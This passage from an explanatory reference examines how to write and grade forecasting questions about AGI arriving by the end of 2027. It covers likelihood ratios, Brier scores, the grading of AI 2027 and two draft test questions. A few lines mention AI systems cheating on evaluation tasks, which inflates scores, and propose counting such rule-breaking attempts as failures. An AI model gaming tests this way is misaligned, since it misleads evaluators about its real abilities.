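A question can instead ask for a date. If the answer is 1 January 2028, a forecast of late 2027 was clearly close. The question must still specify which of the six dates counts, and it may stay open for decades.

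Asking for an exact year also creates a sharp cutoff at the end of each year. Another Manifold market asks in which year AI will be able to replace remote workers. If the system arrived on 1 January 2028 instead of 31 December 2027, the winning answer would change from 2027 to 2028. The creator doesn't require the system to be public, but expects to "err on the side of disbelieving" companies' private claims.

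With a series of yearly deadlines, narrowly missing one matters less. If a system arrives on 2 January 2028, "before 2028" resolves no but "before 2029" resolves yes. If no system ever arrives, both resolve no. The probabilities also show when forecasters expect the event. In the Hendrycks market, traders gave 12% for a release before 2027, 19% before 2028 and 30% before 2029, which implies a 7% chance during 2027 and 11% during 2028.

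| Remedy | Evidence that arrives late | A system that is one day late | A pause that delays the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence window | counts if it arrives within the window | still a no | still a no |
| Question that asks for a date | can count whenever it arrives | changes the answer by one day | makes the answer later |
| Yearly deadlines | counts only if the rules also include a window | a no for one year and a yes for the next | a no for more of the years |

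A series also repeats any mistake in its criteria. Manifold's "before 2027" market is one of a set running to "before 2048", all with the same loose description of AGI. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* records that the creator deleted their account, so the site's moderators had to decide how to resolve the whole set. They later tied the "before 2027" market to another market on the year of AGI. One trader suspected that moderators would be more conservative than the creator, which would lower the chance of a yes resolution without any change in AI.

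Manifold's question *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* uses later polls to decide which year first had AGI. This gives evidence plenty of time to emerge, but voters may have changed their idea of AGI by then, in which case the polls would not fairly test a claim made in 2024.

For a claim about the end of 2027, it seems best to set yearly deadlines and allow time after each one for evidence to appear. The extra time allows for slow testing and publication, and the later deadlines distinguish a system that arrives in early 2028 from one that still hasn't arrived in 2030. The question would still wrongly resolve as "no" if a developer kept a qualifying system secret until after the evidence window closed.

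## What a yes or a no would say about the forecasters

Even if the resolver gets the answer right, one outcome is weak evidence about most forecasters. It can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can still give us reason to trust one forecaster more than another who disagreed.

### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance and forecaster B gives it 5%. The likelihood ratio compares them by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it. A yes favours A by 10 to 1 (50 ÷ 5), while a no favours B by only 1.9 to 1 (95 ÷ 50).

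Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should be about 91% confident in A's forecast after a yes (10 ÷ 11), but only about 66% confident in B's after a no (1.9 ÷ 2.9). A no is weaker evidence because A also gave it a 50% chance.

More questions would help. If A and B disagreed by the same amount on four independent questions and all four resolved no, the evidence would favour B by 13 to 1 (1.9⁴). But most questions about AGI by 2027 depend on the same few developments, so four of them would provide much less evidence than that.

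The imbalance can be even greater in practice. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

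### The Brier score

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Score after a yes | Score after a no |
|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (5%) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

A no would favor B over A by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 to 1, even though B's Brier score would be a hundred times smaller. Over a long series of questions with these same forecasts, B would have the better average score if fewer than 27.5% resolved yes, and A would if more did. Brier scores are most useful as averages over many questions, and a single result can't show whether the yes rate is above or below that threshold.

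Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Counting hits doesn't give them that incentive. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Without a probability for each forecast, readers can't tell whether 48% is good, because it would be poor if the predicted events were likely and excellent if they were unlikely.

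### When the resolver may be wrong

So far, the calculation assumes that the question resolves yes if and only if AGI exists. Suppose instead that the rules produce a false yes 10% of the time when there is no AGI, and miss AGI 30% of the time when it does exist. For a forecaster who gives AGI a probability p, the chance of a yes resolution is:

0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)

For A, this is 0.35 + 0.05 = 40%. For B, it is 0.035 + 0.095 = 13%. A yes now favours A by only 3.1 to 1 (40 ÷ 13), and a no favours B by 1.45 to 1 (87 ÷ 60). Each kind of error does its own damage:

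| Errors in the resolution | A yes favours A by | A no favours B by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| False yes 10% of the time | 3.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Missed AGI 30% of the time | 10 to 1 | 1.48 to 1 |
| Both | 3.1 to 1 | 1.45 to 1 |

Loose criteria therefore make both answers less informative, because a yes may be false and a no may miss a real arrival. Even a small rate of false yeses matters a lot when one forecaster thinks AGI is unlikely. Of B's 13% chance of a yes, 9.5 percentage points come from resolver error.

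A and B could also reasonably keep disagreeing after a yes. By their own numbers, B should then put the chance that AGI really exists at only 27% (3.5 ÷ 13), and A should put it at 88% (35 ÷ 40). B's doubts would be much more credible if he had pointed out the risk of a false yes before the question resolved.

### Grading *AI 2027* before its deadline

People can also check a forecaster's earlier predictions without waiting for the deadline. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded what *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. Overall, they put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

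That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central, so they averaged within categories first. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their method is reasonable for judging what AI can do, but another could have made the scenario look considerably more accurate.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. A grader should use the 1.04 figure to judge whether the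 model was sound and the 0.66 figure to judge whether readers got accurate information.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this grade came mostly from a revised estimate of uplift's level, not its rate of growth. According to the AI Futures Project (2026), its forecasters had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and by late 2025 it was about as high as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. The 17% therefore makes progress during 2025 look slower than it probably was.

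In August, Lifland and colleagues revised the overall pace to 70–90% and used 75% for their projections. They also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly, so the revision doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. They recorded new misses in the story too. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and it described the leading US companies as more secure than they were.

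The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%, so a modest disagreement about the pace can move the forecast across the end of 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace, but in February the group had expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the later milestones.

The graders were grading their own work, and some of the scenario is hard to grade. One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (that it has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong. It would also be unfair to count how many details came true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving one detail about the AIs' goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said any single detail of this kind would be unlikely. Comparing the pace of events with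 the predicted pace avoids that problem, provided events are still moving in roughly the predicted direction.

### What Anthropic's forecast implied for 2026

Anthropic forecast powerful AI for late 2026 or early 2027 but published few predictions for the months before then. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for the forecast to come true. He assumed powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and worked backwards, shortening the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its original length.

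| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI usually manages inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | much faster than humans | all, or virtually all, research engineering |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought the end of 2026 would look like the table's entry for March, and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

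The fast timeline did well at first on task length. Greenblatt guessed that a model's time horizon on real work inside an AI company was about half its horizon on METR's tests. METR evaluated an early Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Half of 16 hours is a working day, which matches the table's entry for March. Greenblatt had expected models to reach that horizon nine months later.

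The June entry is harder to check. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, which would need a horizon of about 160 hours on METR's tests. METR made three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. Only the estimate that counts cheating as success is long enough.

The evidence on speed is just as mixed. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made their coding about four times as fast on average, which would put the company ahead of the table. But Kokotajlo estimated only a twofold speedup in August. Greenblatt had privately estimated a 1.7-fold speedup for AI research labour as a whole, a broader category than coding or engineering. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) includes a post whose title says he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold figure were real.

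By the summer, progress had probably been faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than Anthropic's forecast required. He had said in advance that in this case he would move his own dates earlier, and that Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

A no would count more against Anthropic the more confident the company was. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic's probability was 50%, and a no would then favour him by about 1.9 to 1, as in the example of A and B. But he notes that Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, while in its actual submission to the government it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If the company meant 25%, a no would favour him by only 1.25 to 1.

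### The record on benchmark forecasts

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since compared their forecasts with events. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. (QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.)

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
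|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models drove all four of these results, so someone who underestimated those models would have been wrong four times for the same reason. The results therefore favour the experts by less than the 65 or so to 1 that would apply if they were independent. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

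The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats the experts' forecasts in a later survey of the institute's panel as another underestimate. After that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of very hard programming problems.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

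| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Although these forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI and fairly accurate about test scores, they badly underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

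### Whether a good record carries over to AGI

In the same survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about what the scores mean. If two forecasters give a benchmark result the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result can't favour either of them.

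In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on existential risk. Here too, a good short-term record didn't show whose long-term view to trust, though the views concerned existential risk rather than when AGI will arrive.

A forecaster can also get important parts right and the conclusion wrong. According to a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's older model of AI timelines, quoted in a comment on the grading of *AI 2027*, she was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make the whole estimate wrong.

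A poor record on benchmarks still matters somewhat. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of Olympiad gold should be less sure of a 2% forecast for AGI, especially if both rest on the same belief about how fast language models improve. But a good record on benchmarks is only weak evidence that someone can forecast AGI.

Forecasters can learn more from early results if they agree in advance on what the results would mean. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how AI would affect society if it achieved various hypothetical evaluation results. If one person thinks a given result would make rapid progress likely and another doesn't, they can see whose prediction comes true once that result occurs.

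Lifland and colleagues made a similar link in a simple model of coding uplift. They assume that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If uplift in August was already 4, the figure Anthropic's staff had reported in April, reaching 20 would take only 13 months, until about September 2027. Anyone can therefore use the model to calculate how much a better measurement of uplift would change the forecast.

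### Telling an update from a redefinition

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but they shouldn't change what counts as success after seeing the outcome. The clearest sign of a real update is a new probability for the same event. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact over nine months. The institute asked the same question about 2040 both times, so the change was in the forecasts.

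Forecasters are also easier to judge if they have said beforehand what would change their estimates. Greenblatt wrote that if June 2026 matched the fast timeline, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. Readers can compare any later change in his estimate with that statement.

An old forecast should be graded on its original terms, even if the forecaster has since found better ones. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that its earlier documents had implied otherwise and that some of its forecasters had been assuming different things. The assumption is sensible for new forecasts, but applying it to old ones could excuse a miss that the original wording would not. The group also edited its supplementary materials, so anyone grading an older forecast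 should find a copy from when the forecast was made.

Forecasters who seem to be retreating are sometimes only correcting a misreading of their earlier forecast. In January 2026, after news articles reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had delayed their timelines, they replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they couldn't "confidently predict a specific year" and objected to the suggestion that they had been confident about 2027. A footnote in the original scenario supports their objection, since it had already given a median of 2028 for one of its authors.

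Vague wording makes honest grading difficult even for someone willing to admit a mistake. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits the writer's own January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs in the summer, he decided he had been wrong, then looked more closely and found the outcome more ambiguous than he had assumed. A two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* marks his claim of a durable US lead as wrong but leaves AGI by 2027 "open", since 18 months remained.

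Forecasters may also find that they chose a bad measure. *AI 2027* predicted that many more Americans would name AI as a major concern, but the survey its authors had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether a different measure would have been better, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but they still listed the prediction as their biggest error. Barnett similarly conceded his 2022 bet before criticizing his own list of tests.

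## How to write a checkable question about AGI by the end of 2027

Barnett and *AI 2027* identified the faults in their measures only after results had come in. Published advice on writing forecasting questions is mostly about finding such faults before anyone makes a forecast.

### Published advice on writing questions

In *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, work through borderline cases, and name a fallback in case a source stops publishing, so that the resolver has little left to decide. A Metaculus checklist for approving questions adds that the headline should claim neither more nor less than the criteria. It also discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because public figures under pressure often choose vague ones, as in Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era."

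Missing data can also make a question impossible to resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,499 questions about current affairs. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 and found three that should be annulled for lack of data. A government shutdown made the data unavailable for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the data for the other two. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, although the margin of error on their estimate extends to 8%. A question about AGI is probably more likely to need annulling than questions in either group, because it stays open for longer and may need a test that nobody runs routinely.

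Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked four chatbots to write questions about the war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, reports that Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without a way to measure them, and Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures would be available. Similarly, a question about AI doing "half of all office work" would set a threshold without a way to measure it, and a question about the best system inside any company would assume that the necessary information would be available.

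A well-worded question can still be useless if its answer wouldn't change anyone's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. They estimated each question's "value of information", roughly how much its answer should change someone's view of whether AI will cause human extinction.

A question about AGI is more useful if its answer would change the estimate substantially. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to replace most remote workers by the end of 2027. A puzzle benchmark would be of little use if AI had a 95% chance of passing it with that ability and a 90% chance without it, since a pass would raise the estimate only to 31%. If the chances of passing a trial of real remote work were 80% with the ability and 10% without it, a pass would raise the estimate to 77% and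 a fail would lower it to 9%.

### Choosing the claim, the tasks and the bar

The clauses of a question are easier to choose when the writer has a particular claim about 2027 in mind. Shane Legg, for example, forecasts a minimal AGI that would do the cognitive things people typically do. These are separate abilities, so a test battery is a natural way to check his claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would do whole jobs, which are hard to reduce to test items, so a panel seems better.

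Either question has to define what counts as one system. A workable rule is that the tester submits every task through the same interface with the same settings. The system may contain several models if it selects between them automatically. This rule excludes a set of specialist programs that needs a person to pick the right one, and testers can apply it without inspecting the system's internal design.

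Evaluators should write the tasks after people have stopped changing the system, and keep them secret until testing ends, so that the system can't have trained on them. The system should still be allowed to store what it learns during the test, because otherwise no system could pass a test of long-term memory.

For Legg's claim, the reference group should be a random sample of adults. Matching the median adult on every ability is a high bar. If people's scores on eight abilities were unrelated, only 0.4% of people would reach the median on all eight (0.5⁸). In practice, people who score well on one ability tend to score well on others, so more would manage it, but probably still a minority. The score that three-quarters of adults reach is closer to what "typically" means.

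The system should get one attempt at each task, as people do. If the tester kept the best of five attempts, a system that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 97% of the time.

The combining rule for Legg's claim should require a pass on every ability, because an AI that lacks one can't do everything people typically do. A system could then fail because of bad luck on a single ability, so the battery needs many tasks for each. Suppose the bar is 70% on each of eight abilities and a system's true success rate on each is 75%. If the results are independent, it would pass all eight only about 24% of the time with 50 tasks per ability, but about 92% of the time with 400. The question about remote work can allow a few failures, so one unusual occupation doesn't decide the outcome.

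### Setting the test conditions

The cost limit should also depend on the claim. For the remote-worker claim, a sensible limit is what a professional would earn for the same work. Legg's claim is about ability, so its limit only has to rule out extravagant spending. A limit of ten times what the evaluator pays a person per task would probably be enough.

The harness should be one that customers can use or that the developer uses for its everyday work. As Chollet argued for ARC-AGI-3, it should contain nothing made for the test.

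The tester should count an attempt that breaks the written rules as a failure, as METR usually does. If the tester excluded such attempts, a system could raise its score by cheating on the tasks it can't do. For example, a system that solved 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheated on the other 40 would score 100%.

The evaluator should have no financial interest in the result. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people have reason to distrust even if it is technically sound.

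The evaluator should also agree to run the tests, and have the money to do so, before the question opens. An announced intention to run them isn't enough, because in Bosse and colleagues' questions, big institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months.

### Dates, corrections and missing evidence

The question should require the system to exist by the end of 31 December 2027 and should accept evidence about it until 30 June 2028. A developer can prove that an unreleased system existed by the deadline by publishing a hash of its files before then. A hash is a short code calculated from the files, and any change to them would almost certainly produce a different code. The extra six months leave time to write tasks in 2028 that no system unchanged since 2027 could have trained on.

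An unreleased system should count if the evaluator can test it. If the developer refuses access, the resolver should ignore the system, even though the question could then wrongly resolve to "no". Voiding the question instead would let any company cancel it by claiming to have a secret AGI.

When a benchmark has faulty tasks, the evaluator should remove them from both the system's results and the human results, then recalculate the bar. If many tasks are faulty, the evaluator should replace them and test again. There is no conversion factor for correcting the scores, as there is for share prices after a stock split. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the closing value of shares of Tesla Inc (TSLA)* (2025) provides for adjusting the price if Tesla splits its stock, which the resolver can do by using the exact number of new shares that replace each old one.

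Some cases will remain doubtful. In the comments on *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, its author suggests that clear wording should stand and that the question's intent should decide only when the wording is ambiguous. A reader replied that people often disagree about which wording is clear. The question should therefore state its purpose and name the people who will decide whether a clause is ambiguous.

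A question should be void only when the evidence can't support an answer. One success is enough for a yes, even if other tests are missing, but a no requires tests of most leading systems. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil points out that voiding a question annoys forecasters who have worked on it, and that the risk may discourage them from taking part. He describes a prediction market, Augur, where people can bet that a question will prove invalid.

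A question writer can ask forecasters for the probabilities of yes, no and void. A forecaster who answers 20% yes, 50% no and 30% void gives yes a 29% chance if the question isn't void (20 ÷ 70). That 29% could be lower than the forecaster's probability of AGI if companies are more likely to refuse tests when their systems are very capable.

### A narrow draft, settled by tests

The two draft questions here are illustrations written for this reference. An organizer would have to name the evaluators and judges before using either one. The first tests a version of Legg's claim.

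*Will one AI system that exists by 31 December 2027 reach, on each of eight mental abilities, a score that three-quarters of adults reach?*

- The purpose is to find out whether AI can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do.
- The abilities are reading and writing, arithmetic, everyday knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, understanding images and speech, understanding other people, learning a new computer program, and using something learned a week earlier. People and systems may keep their own notes.
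- The evaluator gives every task to the system through one interface, with the same settings. The system may contain several models if it chooses between them without human help.
- The evaluator writes 400 tasks for each ability after 31 December 2027 and keeps them secret until testing ends.
- The evaluator also gives the tasks to a random sample of 400 adults and estimates the score that three-quarters of adults reach on each ability. The system must reach that score on all eight, with one attempt at each task.
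- The system's average cost per task may be at most ten times what the evaluator pays a person.
- By the deadline, the harness must be available to customers or in everyday use at the developer. It may contain nothing made for these tests.
- An attempt that breaks the written rules counts as a failure, for people and systems alike.
- The developer must stop changing the system by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. An unreleased system counts only if the developer publishes a hash of its files by then and lets the evaluator test it.
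- The evaluator publishes the results by 30 June 2028. It has agreed in advance to do so and has no financial interest in any AI developer. If it withdraws, a named substitute takes over.
- The evaluator removes faulty tasks from everyone's results. If more than a fifth of the tasks for an ability are faulty, it replaces them and repeats that test.
- Three named referees with no financial interest decide doubtful cases by majority and publish their reasons. They follow clear wording, and use the stated purpose only where the wording is unclear.
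- The question resolves yes if any system passes. It resolves no if none passes and the evaluator has tested the strongest system it could get from at least four of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Otherwise it is void.

This test is easier to pass than Legg's own proposal, which adds months of searching for weak points. A "no" would therefore be clearer evidence against his forecast than a "yes" would be for it.

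### A broad draft, settled by a panel

The second draft tests Aschenbrenner's idea of a drop-in remote worker.

*Will a panel find that one AI system that exists by 31 December 2027 can do the work of a competent remote professional in at least 16 of 20 occupations?*

- The purpose is to find out whether an employer could use an AI in place of a remote professional in most kinds of computer-based work.
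- Before the question opens, the organizer draws 20 occupations at random from those that people can do entirely by computer, and publishes the list.
- The organizer also names five panel members and two substitutes, none with a financial interest in an AI developer. The panel decides by majority and publishes its reasons. Before forecasting begins, it publishes practice verdicts on two 2026 systems.
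- In each occupation, an independent evaluator gives the system and at least five professionals the same five assignments, each about a week's work for a person. The instructions change partway through each assignment, and the fifth depends on the first four.
- The evaluator writes the assignments after 31 December 2027 and keeps them secret until testing ends. Experienced practitioners judge the results without knowing who produced them.
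- The system succeeds in an occupation if the practitioners accept its fifth assignment and accept at least as many of the five as they do for the median professional. The panel checks that the practitioners applied a reasonable standard.
- The system gets no more help than a new remote employee would, and nobody may choose among several versions of its work. It may cost no more than the professional's pay for the same assignment.
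- The system receives every assignment through one interface, with the same settings, and may choose between several models itself. By the deadline, its harness must be available to customers or in everyday use at the developer, and may contain nothing made for these assignments.
- Work that breaks the written rules counts as a failed assignment.
- The developer must stop changing the system by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. An unreleased system counts only if the developer publishes a hash by then and allows testing. The panel accepts evidence until 30 June 2028.
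- The panel may accept another group's tests if they meet these standards. It removes a faulty assignment from everyone's results, and treats the occupation as untested if more than one is faulty or if the fifth is.
- In doubtful cases, the panel follows clear wording and uses the stated purpose only where the wording is unclear.
- The question resolves yes if one system succeeds in at least 16 occupations. It resolves no if the strongest available systems from at least four of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each fail in at least five, and no other system has succeeded in 16. Otherwise it is void.

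Forecasters can see from the practice verdicts how strict the panel is, which they can't do with the Marcus–Brundage bet. The panel also rules on completed work, so it never has to guess what a bigger budget would have achieved.

### Trying the drafts on hard cases

| Hard case | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes everything except long-term memory | doesn't pass | doesn't pass if it fails the fifth assignment in five or more occupations |
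| A system passes only with its maker's harness | passes if the harness is in ordinary use and has nothing made for the test | the same |
| An evaluator first tests a system in February 2028 | can pass, if people stopped changing it by the deadline | the same |
| A company announces AGI without tests | has no effect | has no effect |

The broad draft singles out the fifth assignment to test memory. If any four acceptable assignments were enough, a system that forgot everything each weekend could pass in every occupation. Both drafts let a system rely on notes, because employers mostly care whether the worker can use last week's information.

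The harness rule still leaves room for dispute. A developer might give its own staff a new memory tool in the last week of December and call it everyday use. The referees or the panel would have to decide whether that counts, and the stated purpose wouldn't help them much. An organizer could tighten the clause by requiring at least 30 days of use before the deadline.

### A dry run on GPT-6 Astra

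OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If the deadline had been the 30th of that month, with the other dates moved to match, an organizer could have looked for the following evidence.

| Clause | Published evidence about Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One system, same settings | OpenAI's launch scores, each at the model's best effort setting | scores at one setting throughout |
| Secret tasks written after the system was fixed | ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which are older than Astra | new tasks for all eight abilities |
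| Reference group | human results on ARC-AGI-3 | results from a random sample of adults |
| Long-term memory | reports that what it learns doesn't last beyond a session | a test a week later, with notes allowed |
| Cost | about $17,000 to $50,000 for a run of ARC-AGI-3 | cost per task, compared with people's pay |
| Cheating | METR's figures for its predecessor | Astra's own rate on these tasks |
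| Whole jobs | 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on workflows with many steps | week-long assignments that professionals also did |

Astra would probably fail the narrow draft's memory requirement, unless its notes compensated. It would probably fail the broad draft too, given its scores on office tasks. But both questions would currently be void, because nobody has run the tests they require on Astra or its rivals.

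Running the tests in either draft would be expensive. In the narrow draft, if the 400 adults each attempted 20 tasks per ability at five minutes a task, each would need about 13 hours. At $30 an hour, their pay alone would be about $160,000. The broad draft needs at least 500 weeks of professional work (20 occupations × 5 people × 5 weeks), which would cost at least $1 million at $2,000 a week. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. A platform could host either question, but someone else would have to pay for the evidence.

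### Whether a question can be both precise and relevant

A sceptic could object that the narrow draft measures the wrong thing, which Gil calls misalignment, and that the broad draft can't be checked properly, which he calls ambiguity. He illustrates misalignment with a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the market resolved "no" even though the launch had happened.

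Wording a question to match its intent more closely can make it harder to resolve. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* compares two questions about a gun-control bill in the US Congress. One asks whether that particular bill will pass with 51 Senate votes. This is easy to check, but the answer would be a misleading no if Congress enacted the same measure as part of another bill. The other asks whether Congress will enact "a bill such as" that one. This is closer to what people want to know, but someone has to decide which bills are similar enough.

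No draft removes both faults, as the objection says, but a question can be useful with some of each. Its usefulness depends on how often the answer is wrong, whatever the reason. Suppose the narrow draft resolves yes 70% of the time when a system is what most people mean by AGI, and 20% of the time when none is. The broad draft has the right target, but its panel errs 15% of the time whether or not such a system exists. A yes would then be 3.5 times as likely with AGI as without it under the narrow draft (70 ÷ 20), and 5.7 times as likely under the broad one (85 ÷ 15). If the panel erred 30% of the time, the broad draft's ratio would fall to 2.3, and the narrow draft would be better.

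An organizer can roughly estimate the panel's error rate by asking a second panel to judge the same practice cases. Two panels that each independently err 15% of the time would disagree on about 26% of cases. If they disagree much more often than that, the written standards need revision. Agreement is less informative because both panels could share the same mistake.

Another approach is to test whether forecasters can predict what other people will conclude. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends this as a supplement to ordinary scoring for topics that are hard to score that way, such as long-range scenarios. It could produce useful feedback before anyone knows whether AGI exists, but it would also reward forecasters for predicting other people's errors.

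### Asking several linked questions

A writer can split a broad claim into several questions. Metaculus suggests replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about its GDP ranking, the dollar's share of reserves and the national debt. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise breaks scenarios about AI and US–China tensions into near-term predictors that a crowd can forecast.

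Splitting a question also keeps a mixed outcome from making the answer unclear. While the US Supreme Court was considering two groups of President Trump's tariffs, Polymarket asked one question about both, and Good Judgment asked about each group separately. The court treated them alike in February 2026, but Adler argues in *One Question, Two Tariffs* that it could have upheld one and struck down the other. Polymarket would then have had to decide which side had won.

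A mixed outcome seems quite likely for AGI. The narrow draft could serve as the question about ability. The question about autonomy could be whether an AI can run a small online shop for 90 days without help and make at least as much money as the median of ten human owners. The question about economic effect could be whether US labour productivity grows by more than 4% in 2029, according to official figures. That date has to be later because firms need time to adopt a new system.

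| Ability | Autonomy | Economic effect | A plausible interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | AI has broad abilities but still needs supervision |
| yes | yes | no | AI can work alone, but few firms have made good use of it |
| no | no | yes | people are getting a lot out of AI with serious gaps |
| yes | yes | yes | most definitions that leave out physical work are probably met or close to it |

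These answers are much more informative than a single yes or no. Someone who doubts Aschenbrenner's claim because AI needs supervision can look at the autonomy question, and someone interested in Legg's claim can ignore the productivity question.

Smaller questions may also help forecasters. Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster consider three to five subquestions before answering each of 500 questions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small, and the research for the subquestions took place two days later, so newer information may explain part of it.

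Linked questions have drawbacks, though. Gil warns that they spread forecasters' attention more thinly, and that people may care less about a question whose connection to the main issue isn't obvious. Linked questions also give people more chances to pick the answer they like. For example, if the result in the table's first row occurred, a company could advertise the "yes" on ability while a critic cited the two "no" answers.

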